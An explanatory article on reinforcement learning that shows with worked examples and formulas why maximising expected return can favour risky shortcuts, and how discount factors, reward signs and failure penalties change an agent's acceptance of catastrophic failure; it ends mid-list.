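# Trading catastrophic failure against expected return in reinforcement learning

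## Agents, returns and irreversible failure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions produce the most reward. The agent receives a number as its reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total, without being told which actions are correct. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs, walking robots, driving systems and, more recently, language models.

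Standard algorithms rank behaviours by their average reward. If a route saves time on most days but destroys the machine on a few, the time saved can outweigh the wrecks in that average, and an agent that has learned its task perfectly will then take the route. Trading catastrophic failure against expected return means deciding how much average reward to give up to make such failures rarer. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, lists manufacturing robotics, autonomous driving and surgical assistance among the settings where a single bad action can do irreparable damage.

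### The decision problem

Take a small robot that has to cross a room to its charger. There is a chair in the way, and an open stairwell to one side. Researchers usually describe a task like this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts:

- The states are the situations the robot can be in, here the squares of the floor.
- The actions are the moves it can make.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every state and action. A command to roll forward might work 95 times in 100 and send the robot one square sideways the other five.
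- The rewards are numbers that score what happens, say −1 for each move and +300 for reaching the charger.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached its square.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode, so a robot that docks after 91 moves has a return of 300 − 91 = 209. Many algorithms also discount, which means that they multiply each reward by a further factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

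G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives this discount factor two roles. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the sum stays finite even if the task never ends. Discounting also favours speed, since at γ = 0.99 a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Losses shrink in the same way. At γ = 0.95, a fall 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.6 per cent of its undiscounted value, so a policy can lead towards a distant hazard while losing almost no discounted return.

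The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. The expected return is the average return over all the ways the episode could unfold, weighted by probability. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and a risk-neutral agent ranks policies by expected return alone.

A robot's trip to the charger is an episodic task, because it ends and the next trip starts afresh. Patrolling a building indefinitely is a continuing task. The plain sum of rewards may then grow without limit, so designers discount later rewards or, as Murphy describes, use the average reward per step instead.

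### Failure as an absorbing state

An episode ends when the agent enters an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and yields no further reward. The charger and the foot of the stairs are both absorbing states. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) models goals and unsafe states as a single set of absorbing states, and calls a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe one.

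Only the rewards make the stairs worse for the agent than the charger. Suppose a designer subtracts one point per move and forgets to add a bonus for docking. If the stairs are nearer than the charger, the agent loses the fewest points by falling down them, because that ends the penalties soonest. Nangue Tasse and colleagues construct a four-state example in which the optimal policy always goes to the unsafe state, for much the same reason.

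Catastrophic failure means entering a state from which the agent cannot recover, such as a crash or a disabling fall. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without resets, classifies a state as irreversible if no sequence of permitted actions leads back to the states where the agent starts. This is slightly broader than an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. A robot on its back at the foot of the stairs can still change state by spinning its wheels, but it cannot get back up the stairs.

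Detecting such states automatically is harder than defining them. One common method trains a classifier to judge whether two successive states are in their original or reversed order. According to *REVERSAL-BENCH*, this method does not work on static failures, presumably because a robot lying still looks the same in either order.

Brushing the chair is a recoverable loss. The robot loses a few points but can still reach every part of the room. The size of a loss does not determine whether it is recoverable. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) built a maze to test risk-averse methods in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. A guard in the maze sometimes demands a payment that averages 32 points, twice the reward for reaching the target. This ruins the episode's return, but the agent can keep moving.

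Plaut models disaster only through the size of the loss. The setting is a bandit, a repeated choice in which actions do not affect later situations, so there is no state in which the agent can get stuck. The reward must therefore represent irreparable harm, and it has an upper bound of 1 but no lower bound. This differs from modelling disaster as a state with no exit, because later gains can in principle offset a large finite loss, whereas an agent trapped in such a state can no longer obtain those gains.

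How much an irreversible failure reduces the measured return depends on whether anyone resets the agent. If each step carries a chance ε of irreversible failure, the probability of still being safe after t steps is (1 − ε)ᵗ. With ε at one in a thousand, an agent fails in 9.5 per cent of 100-step episodes. Over 5,000 steps with no reset, it fails with probability 99.3 per cent. Resets limit this compounding, as *REVERSAL-BENCH* stresses, and they also limit how much measured return a failure can take away. A robot wrecked in an episodic task misses one docking and starts the next episode intact, whereas wrecking someone's only real robot loses every docking it would have made afterwards.

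### The spread of returns behind one average

Because transitions are random, the same policy produces different returns on different runs. Those returns, with their probabilities, form the policy's return distribution. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) focuses on this distribution, in contrast to the common approach of modelling only its mean.

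*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) describes two policies with nearly equal mean returns. A simulated car can reach its goal by a shortcut through a belt of hazardous ground or by a detour around it. As for the robot above, the reward is −1 for each step and 300 for reaching the goal. A crash gives a reward of −40 and ends the episode.

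| Route | Outcome | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Arrives after 91 steps | 86.5% | 209 |
| Shortcut | Crashes in the hazard belt | 13.5% | about −85 on average |
| Detour | Arrives after 136 steps | 100% | 164 |

(The −85 follows from the other figures: the crash penalty plus roughly 45 steps already taken.)

The shortcut has a mean return of 169.4 and the detour 164, a difference of about 3 per cent. Yet no trip by the shortcut returns close to 169. In nearly seven trips out of eight it returns 45 points more than the detour, and in the rest about 250 points less. The mean alone is not enough to determine how rare the bad outcome is, because a route that returned 209 on 999 trips in 1,000 and about −39,400 on the remaining one would have the same mean.

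A risk-neutral agent prefers the action with the higher mean return, even if the difference is tiny. Bellemare and colleagues give an example with two actions, one that always yields 0 and one that yields 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal chance, where ε is a small positive number. The gamble has a mean of ε, so it is the only optimal choice however small ε is. Similarly, the agent prefers the shortcut to the detour until the shortcut's chance of failure exceeds the break-even probability, at which the two means are equal.

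Learning the whole distribution of returns does not by itself make an agent more cautious. The algorithm of Bellemare and colleagues estimates the full distribution, which helped it learn, but it still picks the action with the highest mean. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the ordinary and distributional versions of DQN, a widely used algorithm that estimates values with a neural network, both aim to maximize expected return. Making the agent more cautious requires a different objective, such as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst share of returns.

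Even an agent that controls its own machine well can still fail catastrophically. In traffic, much of the randomness comes from other road users. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) gives this as the reason a driving policy with a high expected return can still have an appreciable chance of an unsafe outcome.

The averages in the table also assume a new car for every trip. Without a replacement, a single car would complete about six shortcuts before crashing and collect roughly 1,250 points in its lifetime. On the detour, it would pass that total on its eighth trip and keep collecting points.

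### How training improves a policy

Value-based methods learn the expected return from taking each action in each state and choosing well afterwards. After each move, Q-learning, the best-known of these methods, shifts its estimate slightly towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The policy is to take the action with the highest estimate.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly. They run a batch of episodes, estimate which small change to the parameters would most increase expected return, and make that change. Greenberg and colleagues describe the effect as making actions that lead to higher returns more probable.

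In both families, a crash counts as one return in an average. Suppose the estimate for the shortcut is 169.4 and moves one per cent of the way towards each new return. A successful trip raises it by 0.4 points, and a crash lowers it by about 2.5. Since there are between six and seven successes for every crash, these changes cancel out and the estimate stays about the same. It includes every crash at full weight and is still higher than the estimate for the detour.

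### Failures during training and failures afterwards

An agent that learns by trial and error causes some accidents during training. These need to be counted separately from those the finished policy causes, because either count can be high while the other is low.

Cliff walking, a standard classroom exercise, shows the first case. The agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one edge, and Q-learning finds the shortest path, right beside the drop. If the agent makes a random move one time in ten, as a way of exploring, it keeps falling off. Without the random moves the falls stop, because nothing in the grid itself makes the agent slip. (A fall here sends the agent back to the start, so it is expensive and not catastrophic.)

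*SafeExplorer* (2026) reports 38,000 to 55,000 falls during learning for three existing methods on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. None of those methods got above a reward of 259, and the target was 2,250. Falls in a simulator use computing time, but nobody could run that experiment on hardware. Many exploration methods are optimistic, meaning they try untested options on the assumption that these may be good. Plaut objects that this assumes later gains can offset early mistakes, which is false when the mistake is irreversible.

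One remedy is a recovery controller that takes over when the robot is at risk of falling. This makes the training count harder to interpret, because a robot that relies on the recovery controller may never learn to stay upright unaided. *SafeExplorer* therefore considers separately whether the trained policy can keep the robot upright without it.

The tradeoff between failure and return is mainly a property of the finished policy, whose failure rate is the share of episodes that end in catastrophic failure once learning is over. The driving experiment of Löhr and colleagues isolates this rate because its agents did not learn by crashing. Each agent planned a route from recorded observations, and the researchers then ran that route 1,000 times under the true crash probabilities. They varied the number of recorded observations of each hazardous cell from 1 to 400. The risk-neutral planner chose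 the shortcut every time and crashed in about 13 per cent of episodes. More data could not have changed its choice, because the shortcut has the higher mean return under the true probabilities.

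## Why maximising expected return can favour the risky shortcut

How much risk a risk-neutral agent accepts on the shortcut depends on the rewards, and a little algebra gives the exact limit.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that reaching the goal earns a reward G, failure costs a penalty F, and every step costs c. The shortcut takes n steps and the detour takes Δ more. The shortcut fails with probability p, after t steps on average, and the detour never fails. The expected returns are:

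- Shortcut: (1 − p)(G − cn) − p(F + ct)
- Detour: G − c(n + Δ)

Requiring the shortcut's return to be the larger, and solving for p, gives the condition

p < cΔ / (G + F − c(n − t))

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Its numerator is the return lost to the detour's extra steps, and its denominator is the difference in return between a successful shortcut and a crash. A crashed agent misses the goal reward and receives the crash penalty, but it avoids the step penalties for the remaining n − t steps.

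On the driving map of Löhr and colleagues, G is 300, F is 40, c is 1, n is 91, Δ is 45 and t is about 45. The break-even probability is 45 / (300 + 40 − 46), or about 0.153. The shortcut crosses twelve hazardous cells, each with a 1.2 per cent chance of a crash, so the probability of crashing somewhere along it is 0.135. Because this is below the break-even probability, the shortcut has a slightly higher mean return.

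Counting only the lost goal reward and the penalty gives 45 / 340, or 0.132, which wrongly predicts the detour. A crash halfway along also saves the car 46 further steps at a point each, enough to change the answer. The choice is close in any case, since the detour would win at 1.4 per cent per cell instead of 1.2.

The choice is much less close on a smaller map in the same paper, where the shortcut takes 8 steps and the detour 26, the goal reward is 40 and the crash penalty is 8. The shortcut crashes in about 27 per cent of drives but still has the higher mean return, 20.4 against 14. By the formula, a risk-neutral driver would keep choosing it until the crash probability reached about 42 per cent. The detour's 18 extra steps use up nearly half of the goal reward, compared with only 15 per cent on the larger map. A higher F would lower the threshold on either map.

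The same rule covers choices other than routes. *TAP* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to carry out real-world tasks safely, applies it to an agent that can either act at once or check first. Maximising expected return favours checking only if the check reduces return by no more than the probability of harm times the loss from that harm.

Planning programs behave as the formula predicts. Monte-Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, simulates many possible futures and usually stores only an average return for each move. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, ran planners of this kind on several tasks with a safe option and a risky one. In one task, wind can push the agent off a cliff on the short route, while the long route is safe. The planners were repeatedly drawn to the shorter, riskier routes. They also remained competitive on expected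 return, which suggests that their objective was responsible and not a poor search. (The researchers built the tasks so that the best average and the best protection against bad outcomes require different choices. The experiment therefore gives no indication of how often such conflicts arise in practice.)

### How the cost of time raises the accepted risk

The step cost c has the most striking effect of any quantity in the formula because it affects both the numerator and the denominator. Raising it lowers the return from the detour and also makes a crash less bad, since the crash avoids more in step costs. If the step cost on the larger driving map were 2 points instead of 1, the break-even probability would rise from 15 to 36 per cent. At about 3.7 points per step it would reach 100 per cent, and a certain crash would have the same return as a safe arrival by the detour.

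Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, works through a textbook example of the same effect. A robot moves on a grid of three rows and four columns with two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and sideways with probability 0.1 each way, so a robot that passes next to the −1 exit can slip into it. Changing only the reward for each ordinary square changes the optimal policy as follows:

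| Reward per step | Optimal policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoids both exits and stays on the grid for ever |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Heads for +1 and takes no risk at all |
| −0.04 | Prefers the safer route, with a small chance of slipping into −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortest route to +1 and accepts the risk of −1 |
| Below −1.6284 | Generally heads for the nearest exit, even if it is −1 |

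Under the no-risk policy, a robot in the square beside the −1 exit drives into a wall repeatedly until a sideways slip carries it clear, because this is the only move from that square that can never end in the −1 exit. With a larger penalty per step, waiting for a slip would lower the expected return more than risking the −1 exit would.

The slip probabilities and the values of the two exits are the same in every row of the table. An engineer who raises the step penalty to make a robot faster therefore also changes how much risk it takes, perhaps without meaning to.

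### Repeated trips and lost futures

On the larger map, the probability of at least one crash in ten drives by the shortcut is 1 − 0.865¹⁰, or about 77 per cent. The shortcut still has the higher expected total over ten drives, at 1,694 points compared with 1,640 for the detour.

If someone replaces the car after every crash, repeating the trip strengthens the case for the shortcut. The shortcut's total return beats the detour's in about 60 per cent of ten-trip runs and about 96 per cent of thousand-trip runs, although a thousand trips on the shortcut wreck about 135 cars. A fleet owner who really does consider a wreck no worse than losing 40 points and the rest of a trip should choose the shortcut.

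If a failed agent is not replaced, the discount factor γ determines how much the lost later trips matter. A reward of one point per step for ever has a discounted value of 1 / (1 − γ), which is 100 points at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. An agent that could gain 10 points by risking this future reward would accept a failure probability of up to 10 per cent at γ = 0.99, but only up to 1 per cent at γ = 0.999.

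The same comparison works for the driving map. Let one car make trip after trip, starting each as soon as it finishes the last, and earning nothing more once it crashes. Discounting every reward by the step at which it arrives gives these break-even probabilities:

| Discount factor | One trip only | Endless trips with one car |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 48% | 48% |
| 0.999 | 19% | 7.7% |
| 0.9999 | 16% | 0.8% |
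| No discounting | 15% | 0% |

At γ = 0.99, future trips barely affect the choice, because a lifetime of detours, discounted to the start, is worth less than 4 points. At γ = 0.999 it is worth about 1,060 points, so the car should take the detour rather than accept the shortcut's 13.5 per cent chance of a crash. Without discounting, the detour is better for any fixed chance of a crash per trip, because its total return grows without limit while the shortcut's expected total stays finite.

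The discount factor γ determines how much weight the agent gives to the future rewards it would lose by wrecking the machine. Setting γ close to 1 may therefore improve safety more than moderately increasing the penalty would. Designers often choose γ for other reasons, such as making learning stable, even though the choice also affects safety.

One common interpretation of γ helps explain the 48 per cent. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) sets out an argument that a risk-neutral agent should weight a future reward by its probability of surviving to collect it. If the chance of dying is known and is the same at every step, this gives ordinary exponential discounting. Gao likewise reads γ = 0.9 as a 10 per cent chance of not reaching the next state. On this reading, γ = 0.99 gives the car a 75 per cent chance of being lost during the 136 steps of the safe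 detour and a 60 per cent chance during the 91 steps of the shortcut, before counting the hazard belt. Because the car is likely to be lost on either route, it has less to lose by entering the hazard belt, and taking fewer steps improves its chance of collecting the reward.

But the discount factor cannot represent the hazard belt. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that γ is the same for all states and actions, so it may be inaccurate when termination depends on what the agent does. The belt is such a case because the danger is in twelve cells that the car can drive around.

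Discounting can also distort a direct measure of risk. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) considers a discounted probability of entering an error state, which never exceeds the true probability and gives more weight to earlier failures. With γ = 0.99, a 13.5 per cent chance of crashing about 45 steps from now counts as 8.6 per cent.

A low enough discount factor γ can even make it optimal for an agent never to reach its goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) compares a five-step route to the goal, whose steps cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with an endless loop that costs 1 per step. At γ = 0.9, the route has a discounted cost of about 11.4 and the loop 10, so the optimal policy stays in the loop forever. At γ = 0.95, the loop costs 20, and going to the goal is better.

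Nearing the end of a task has much the same effect as heavy discounting, since little future is left to lose. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that chats with a person until the person's accumulated satisfaction runs out. Suppose satisfaction is at 10 and one reply remains. A moderate answer earns 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for a mean of 7. A very detailed answer earns 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for a mean of 4.5. A vague request for more detail always earns 1.

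The conversation stops when satisfaction reaches zero, so the assistant can never lose more than the 10 points it has. With this limit, the detailed answer has a mean of 9 and the moderate answer a mean of 8, although the moderate answer looks best when losses are counted in full. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this limited liability, by analogy with a company whose owners do not pay all of its debts. Someone else may still bear the remaining 90 points of harm.

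The possible loss of future rewards favours caution. The detailed reply ends the conversation 5 per cent of the time. If the rest of the conversation would be worth the same after either reply as long as it continued, the vague reply would have the higher expected return once the rest was worth more than 160 points. An agent maximising the same expected total throughout can therefore be cautious early in a task and reckless on its last move.

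### When staying alive costs reward

In Gao's grid, a high enough penalty per step makes it optimal for the robot to head for the bad exit. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a general version of this result in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They define death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. They show that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, death is equivalent to entering an absorbing state that always gives a reward of 0.

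Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its environment exactly. If no reward is negative and some available action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative and a fatal action is available, the agent takes it, because death has value 0 and every way of staying alive has negative value.

Adding the same constant to every reward in an endless task normally leaves the best policy unchanged. That does not hold here, because the reward after death stays at 0. Shifting the other rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

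On the driving map, adding a small constant to the rewards can change what the car should do. Adding 1 to every reward that the car receives before the episode ends removes the step penalty. The detour then returns 300 and the shortcut about 254, so the car should switch to the detour. Adding 2 instead gives the car a point for each step, so without discounting it does best by driving around for ever.

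Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was able to, before it could become a threat to people. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is a safety risk, and that it is hard to design a relatively safe way for one to destroy itself. Their agents are mathematical ideals that no computer could run, so the theorems do not establish what a trained system will do.

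Experiments have found that the sign of the reward can bias an agent towards either prolonging or ending an episode. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns its reward from demonstrations, and the choice of formula can make that reward always positive or always negative. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for the resulting bias with a minimal task, in which the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. All rewards are +1 in one version of the task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a built-in preference for ending episodes does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version.

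*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that agents with always-positive rewards failed to learn any of the larger tasks, and their episodes ran to the time limit. Always-negative rewards worked well when finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could end in other ways, the agents found quicker ways to end them, so episodes were shorter and fewer succeeded. With rewards that could be positive or negative, episodes were slightly longer and the agents completed the task.

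Walking robots need a similar balance. Many simulated walkers receive a survival bonus for each time step they stay upright. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a two-legged walker, and tested all the trained policies without the bonus. A bonus of 1 clearly worked best. With no bonus, the walker struggled to discover a basic gait. With too large a bonus, the algorithm collected it and neglected the rest of the task, so rewarding a robot for staying upright does not necessarily teach it to walk safely.

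### Cliff walking and exploratory slips

The cliff-walking exercise also has a shortcut and a detour. The usual grid has four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are the cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step. If it falls, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. The shortest path runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while a path along the top row takes 17.

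If one move in ten is random, and one in four random moves from an edge square goes over the cliff, the agent has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling at each step along the edge. Over the ten edge squares, its chance of falling is about 22 per cent.

Q-learning and a related algorithm called SARSA treat these slips differently. Suppose the agent moves right from one edge square to the next:

1. Both algorithms record the reward of −1 for the step.
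2. Q-learning adds the value of the *best* action in the new square, which is to carry on to the right.
3. SARSA adds the value of the action that the agent *actually takes* next, which now and then is a step over the cliff.
4. Each algorithm moves its estimate for the first square a little towards its own sum.

In Q-learning, the heavy loss therefore stays attached to the action of stepping down, which the best policy never takes. The edge squares keep their high values and the algorithm learns the path along the edge. In SARSA, the occasional falls lower the values of the edge squares themselves, and the lower values spread back along the path. The agent learns to walk further from the drop. (The name SARSA comes from the sequence in each update: state, action, reward, state, action.)

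Q-learning has found the better path for an agent that never slips, but while the random moves continue it collects less reward than SARSA.

SARSA also maximises expected return, but for a policy that includes the random moves. Under that policy, the edge is worse on average than the detour. A fall loses about 106 points, counting the steps that the agent has to repeat, while the top row takes 4 extra steps. The detour is therefore better when the chance of falling from the edge is above a break-even point of just under 4 per cent, and the actual chance is 22 per cent. Taking the detour does not make SARSA risk-averse, because a risk-averse agent would give up some expected return to avoid falls.

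*On-Policy Learning*, a textbook section, compares SARSA and Q-learning on a small task in which one move leads to a square where random actions are very dangerous. With 20 per cent exploration, SARSA gives the safe move a value of 9.27 and the dangerous move 7.90. With exploration reduced to 10 per cent, the values are 13.04 and 13.95, so the dangerous move becomes the better choice. Q-learning gives the two moves values of 19.48 and 23.28 whatever the exploration rate.

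In the cliff example, the path along the edge becomes the best one only when the rate of random moves falls somewhere below one in a hundred. If the designer gradually reduces that rate to zero, SARSA also learns the path along the edge. This does no harm if the finished agent never makes a random move. *On-Policy Learning* recommends SARSA for an agent that will keep exploring after deployment, such as a robot near a flight of stairs.

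On the driving map, the 13.5 per cent crash probability comes from the terrain, so it remains when the agent stops making random moves. Q-learning and SARSA would then both learn the shortcut, because it has the higher average return.

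## Penalising failure: how large a penalty is enough

On the larger driving map, the crash penalty is 40 points and the risk-neutral car takes the shortcut, whose mean return is about 5.4 points higher than the detour's 164. The car crashes on 13.5 per cent of shortcut trips, so each extra point of penalty lowers the shortcut's mean return by 0.135 points and leaves the detour's unchanged. Raising the penalty by 40, to about 80, makes the two returns equal, and with any larger penalty the detour is optimal.

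Solving the break-even formula for the penalty gives the general rule:

F = cΔ / p − G + c(n − t)

The crash probability p is in the denominator, so rarer failures need larger penalties. If each hazardous cell wrecked the car 0.12 per cent of the time instead of 1.2 per cent, the shortcut would crash on 1.4 per cent of trips and F would need to exceed about 2,900. On the smaller map, where the shortcut crashes on 27 per cent of trips, raising F from 8 to about 32 is enough.

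Discounting also raises the penalty required, because it favours the faster route and shrinks a penalty that arrives late. At γ = 0.99, the penalty must be about 530 for a single trip on the larger map.

A designer who knows p and Δ can calculate the penalty, but could just as well choose the route by hand. Finding a sufficient penalty from less precise facts about a task is harder.

### Finite penalties in deterministic tasks

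*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) sorts states by whether failure is still avoidable. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. From any other state, failure is unavoidable even if it hasn't happened yet, as when a car is heading for a wall too fast to stop in time.

Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Every action has a certain outcome.
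- Rewards are bounded.
- The agent starts in the viability kernel.
- From any doomed state, failure follows within a fixed time T, whatever the agent does.

There is then a finite penalty threshold F* above which every optimal policy avoids failure and earns the highest return that a failure-free policy can earn. Raising the penalty further doesn't reduce this return, because a policy that never fails never incurs the penalty. The same holds on the driving map, even though crashes there are random, because the detour is entirely safe. The optimal car earns a return of 164 whether the penalty is 81 or 81 million.

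For a task that runs in discrete steps, this threshold is sufficient:

F* = [R_d (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − V_min] / γ^T

R_d is the highest reward per step in a doomed state. V_min is the lowest value of the best safe policy over all states in the viability kernel. R_out is the highest reward for a step that leaves the kernel or lies outside it, and R_in is the lowest reward for a step that ends inside it. The bracket therefore compares the most reward an agent could collect on its way to failure with the least it could collect by staying safe. Dividing by γ^T compensates for discounting, because the penalty may arrive T steps late.

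The required penalty rises steeply with the delay T. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a shelf under a deliberately bad reward. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains 1 point per unit of time while falling. Crossing takes 5 units, and a reward one unit of time away is discounted to 37 per cent of its value. The penalty for hitting the ground must exceed about 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit, 39 if it lasts 3, and 295 if it lasts 5. Where one doomed state leads to another, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earlier one, which here would mean penalising the robot for falling off the shelf rather than for hitting the ground.

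The penalty needed also depends on the task reward. In their second example, a satellite with a small thruster must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If the only reward is 1 point for sitting at the equilibrium position, any penalty above zero is enough. A looser reward gives 1 point for being near the right distance at any speed, so a satellite that is about to crash can still collect points. The penalty then has to be 111. A third reward subtracts points for high speed and for using the thruster, and the penalty has to be 136. These last two penalties are about a hundred times the rewards, partly because the discount factor is only 0.6.

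The result can fail when the environment is random. Massiani and colleagues expect it to carry over to tasks where the agent can stay safe against every disturbance, but expect penalties to harm performance where the agent cannot. For example, suppose the detour also wrecked the car once in a thousand trips, and the car could instead stay parked for a return of zero. Any penalty above about 164,000 would then make parking the optimal policy.

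A fixed penalty also cannot reliably produce a small failure rate other than zero. If the car's owner accepts a crash on 5 per cent of trips, the best policy takes the shortcut at random on 37 per cent of them. But the car always takes the shortcut if the penalty is just under 80, and never takes it if the penalty is just over 80. At the break-even penalty, the mean return is the same however often the car takes the shortcut, so 37 per cent is no better than 0 or 100.

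The proof also assumes exact values. A neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so a huge negative value outside the viability kernel can distort the estimates inside the kernel. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough when the values are approximated.

### A bound from the time to failure

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives a similar bound that depends on only four numbers. It also assumes deterministic moves. In this version, a failed agent stays where it is forever and loses C points on every later step. The discounted total is C / (1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 losing C points per step is equivalent to a single penalty of 100C.

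The highest and lowest rewards per step are r_max and r_min. The horizon H* is the longest that failure can take to arrive once it has become unavoidable. A car approaching a pedestrian has to look no further ahead than the time it needs to brake to a stop.

An agent that takes an unsafe action collects at most r_max for H* steps and then loses C per step. An agent that takes a safe action can stay safe for ever and collect at least r_min per step. The safe action therefore has the higher value if

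(r_max (1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*) / (1 − γ) < r_min / (1 − γ)

which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

Take a car that earns between 0 and 1 point per step for its progress, with γ = 0.99 and H* = 10. The bound is 1 / 0.904 − 1, or about 0.106 per step. To check, ten steps at full speed are worth 9.56 discounted points, and losing 0.106 points per step from then on is worth −9.56. The two cancel, which leaves the reckless car level with a safe car that earns nothing. Other horizons and discount factors give very different penalties:

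| γ | H* | Minimum C per step | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 37,600 | 376,000 |

Massiani and colleagues' formula gives a single penalty of about 12.7 for the first row. The two penalties are close because both calculations compare the highest possible return before failure with the lowest possible return without failure.

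The bound does not cover the driving map, where a car that enters a hazardous cell usually drives out again. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes, but it does not work as written. It counts an action as safe if the agent can then keep its probability of failure below some limit, and assumes that any other action leads to failure within H steps with at least some minimum probability. They note that this minimum cannot exceed the limit. Their condition on C then has no solution unless every reward is negative. A safe action may carry a risk just under the limit, so a larger penalty lowers its guaranteed value at least as fast as it lowers the best-case value of an unsafe one.

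The deterministic version led to a practical algorithm. The agent learns a model of its environment, uses it to simulate ten steps ahead from states it has already visited, and recalculates C after each episode from the highest and lowest rewards so far. Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. Failure meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. The algorithm matched or beat the returns of four safe-learning methods that did not learn a model, with far fewer failures.

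A better comparison for judging the penalty is the same algorithm with C set to zero, which learned about as quickly but failed more often. The proof uses the worst prediction from a set of learned models, but the full algorithm averages the predictions because using the worst one made the agents too cautious to explore.

### A penalty for any task reward

Nangue Tasse and colleagues look for a penalty that depends on the environment and the range of rewards, but not on which behaviour the designer rewards. Their Minmax penalty is the smallest one for which every optimal policy minimises the probability of failure, whatever the task rewards within that range. Two properties of the environment bound it. The diameter is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, taken over starting states and over policies that do eventually finish. The controllability measures how far the choice of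 policy can change the probability of failure, and the proof uses it as the smallest such change. A sufficient penalty is

F = (r_max − r_min) × diameter / controllability

The numerator is the largest advantage in task rewards that one policy could have over another. A safer policy's probability of incurring the penalty is lower by at least the controllability, so dividing by the controllability makes the penalty large enough to outweigh any such advantage.

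Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried a range of penalties on their four-state chain-walk example. Small penalties left the optimal policy unsafe, and large ones made learning take longer.

A simpler chain shows how the bound works. One action reaches the goal in a single step but fails 10 per cent of the time, and the other takes two steps and never fails. If every step has a reward of −1 and failure has a penalty of F, the short way has an expected loss of 0.9 + 0.1F and the long way loses 2, so the agent takes the long way once F exceeds 11. But the bound has to hold for all step rewards between −1 and 0. In the worst case, the short step has a reward of 0 and the long way still loses 2, so F must exceed 20. The bound gives the same threshold, since a diameter of 2 divided by a controllability of 0.1 is 20.

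On the driving map, even if the car can choose only between the shortcut and the detour, the formula gives a bound of 300 × 136 / 0.135, or about 300,000, whereas a penalty of 80 is enough for the actual rewards. Most of the excess arises because the formula ignores the task's particular rewards. If every step of the shortcut gave a reward of 299 and every step of the detour gave −1, the required penalty would be about 189,000.

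The 2023 version of *ROSARL* also stated, incorrectly, that any penalty smaller than this bound makes the optimal policy unsafe for all task rewards. If the safe route took 91 steps and the hazardous one 136, the car would choose the safe route without any penalty, since it would be faster and safer. The original map is also a counterexample, because a penalty of 100 is far below 300,000 and already makes the detour optimal. However, a penalty below the Minmax value does fail for at least one set of task rewards.

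A 2024 presentation of the work corrects the claim. It gives a lower and an upper bound on the Minmax penalty instead of an exact value, and adds that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. The practical algorithm therefore uses a rough estimate. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, describe it in its simplest form:

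1. The agent learns the value of each state as usual.
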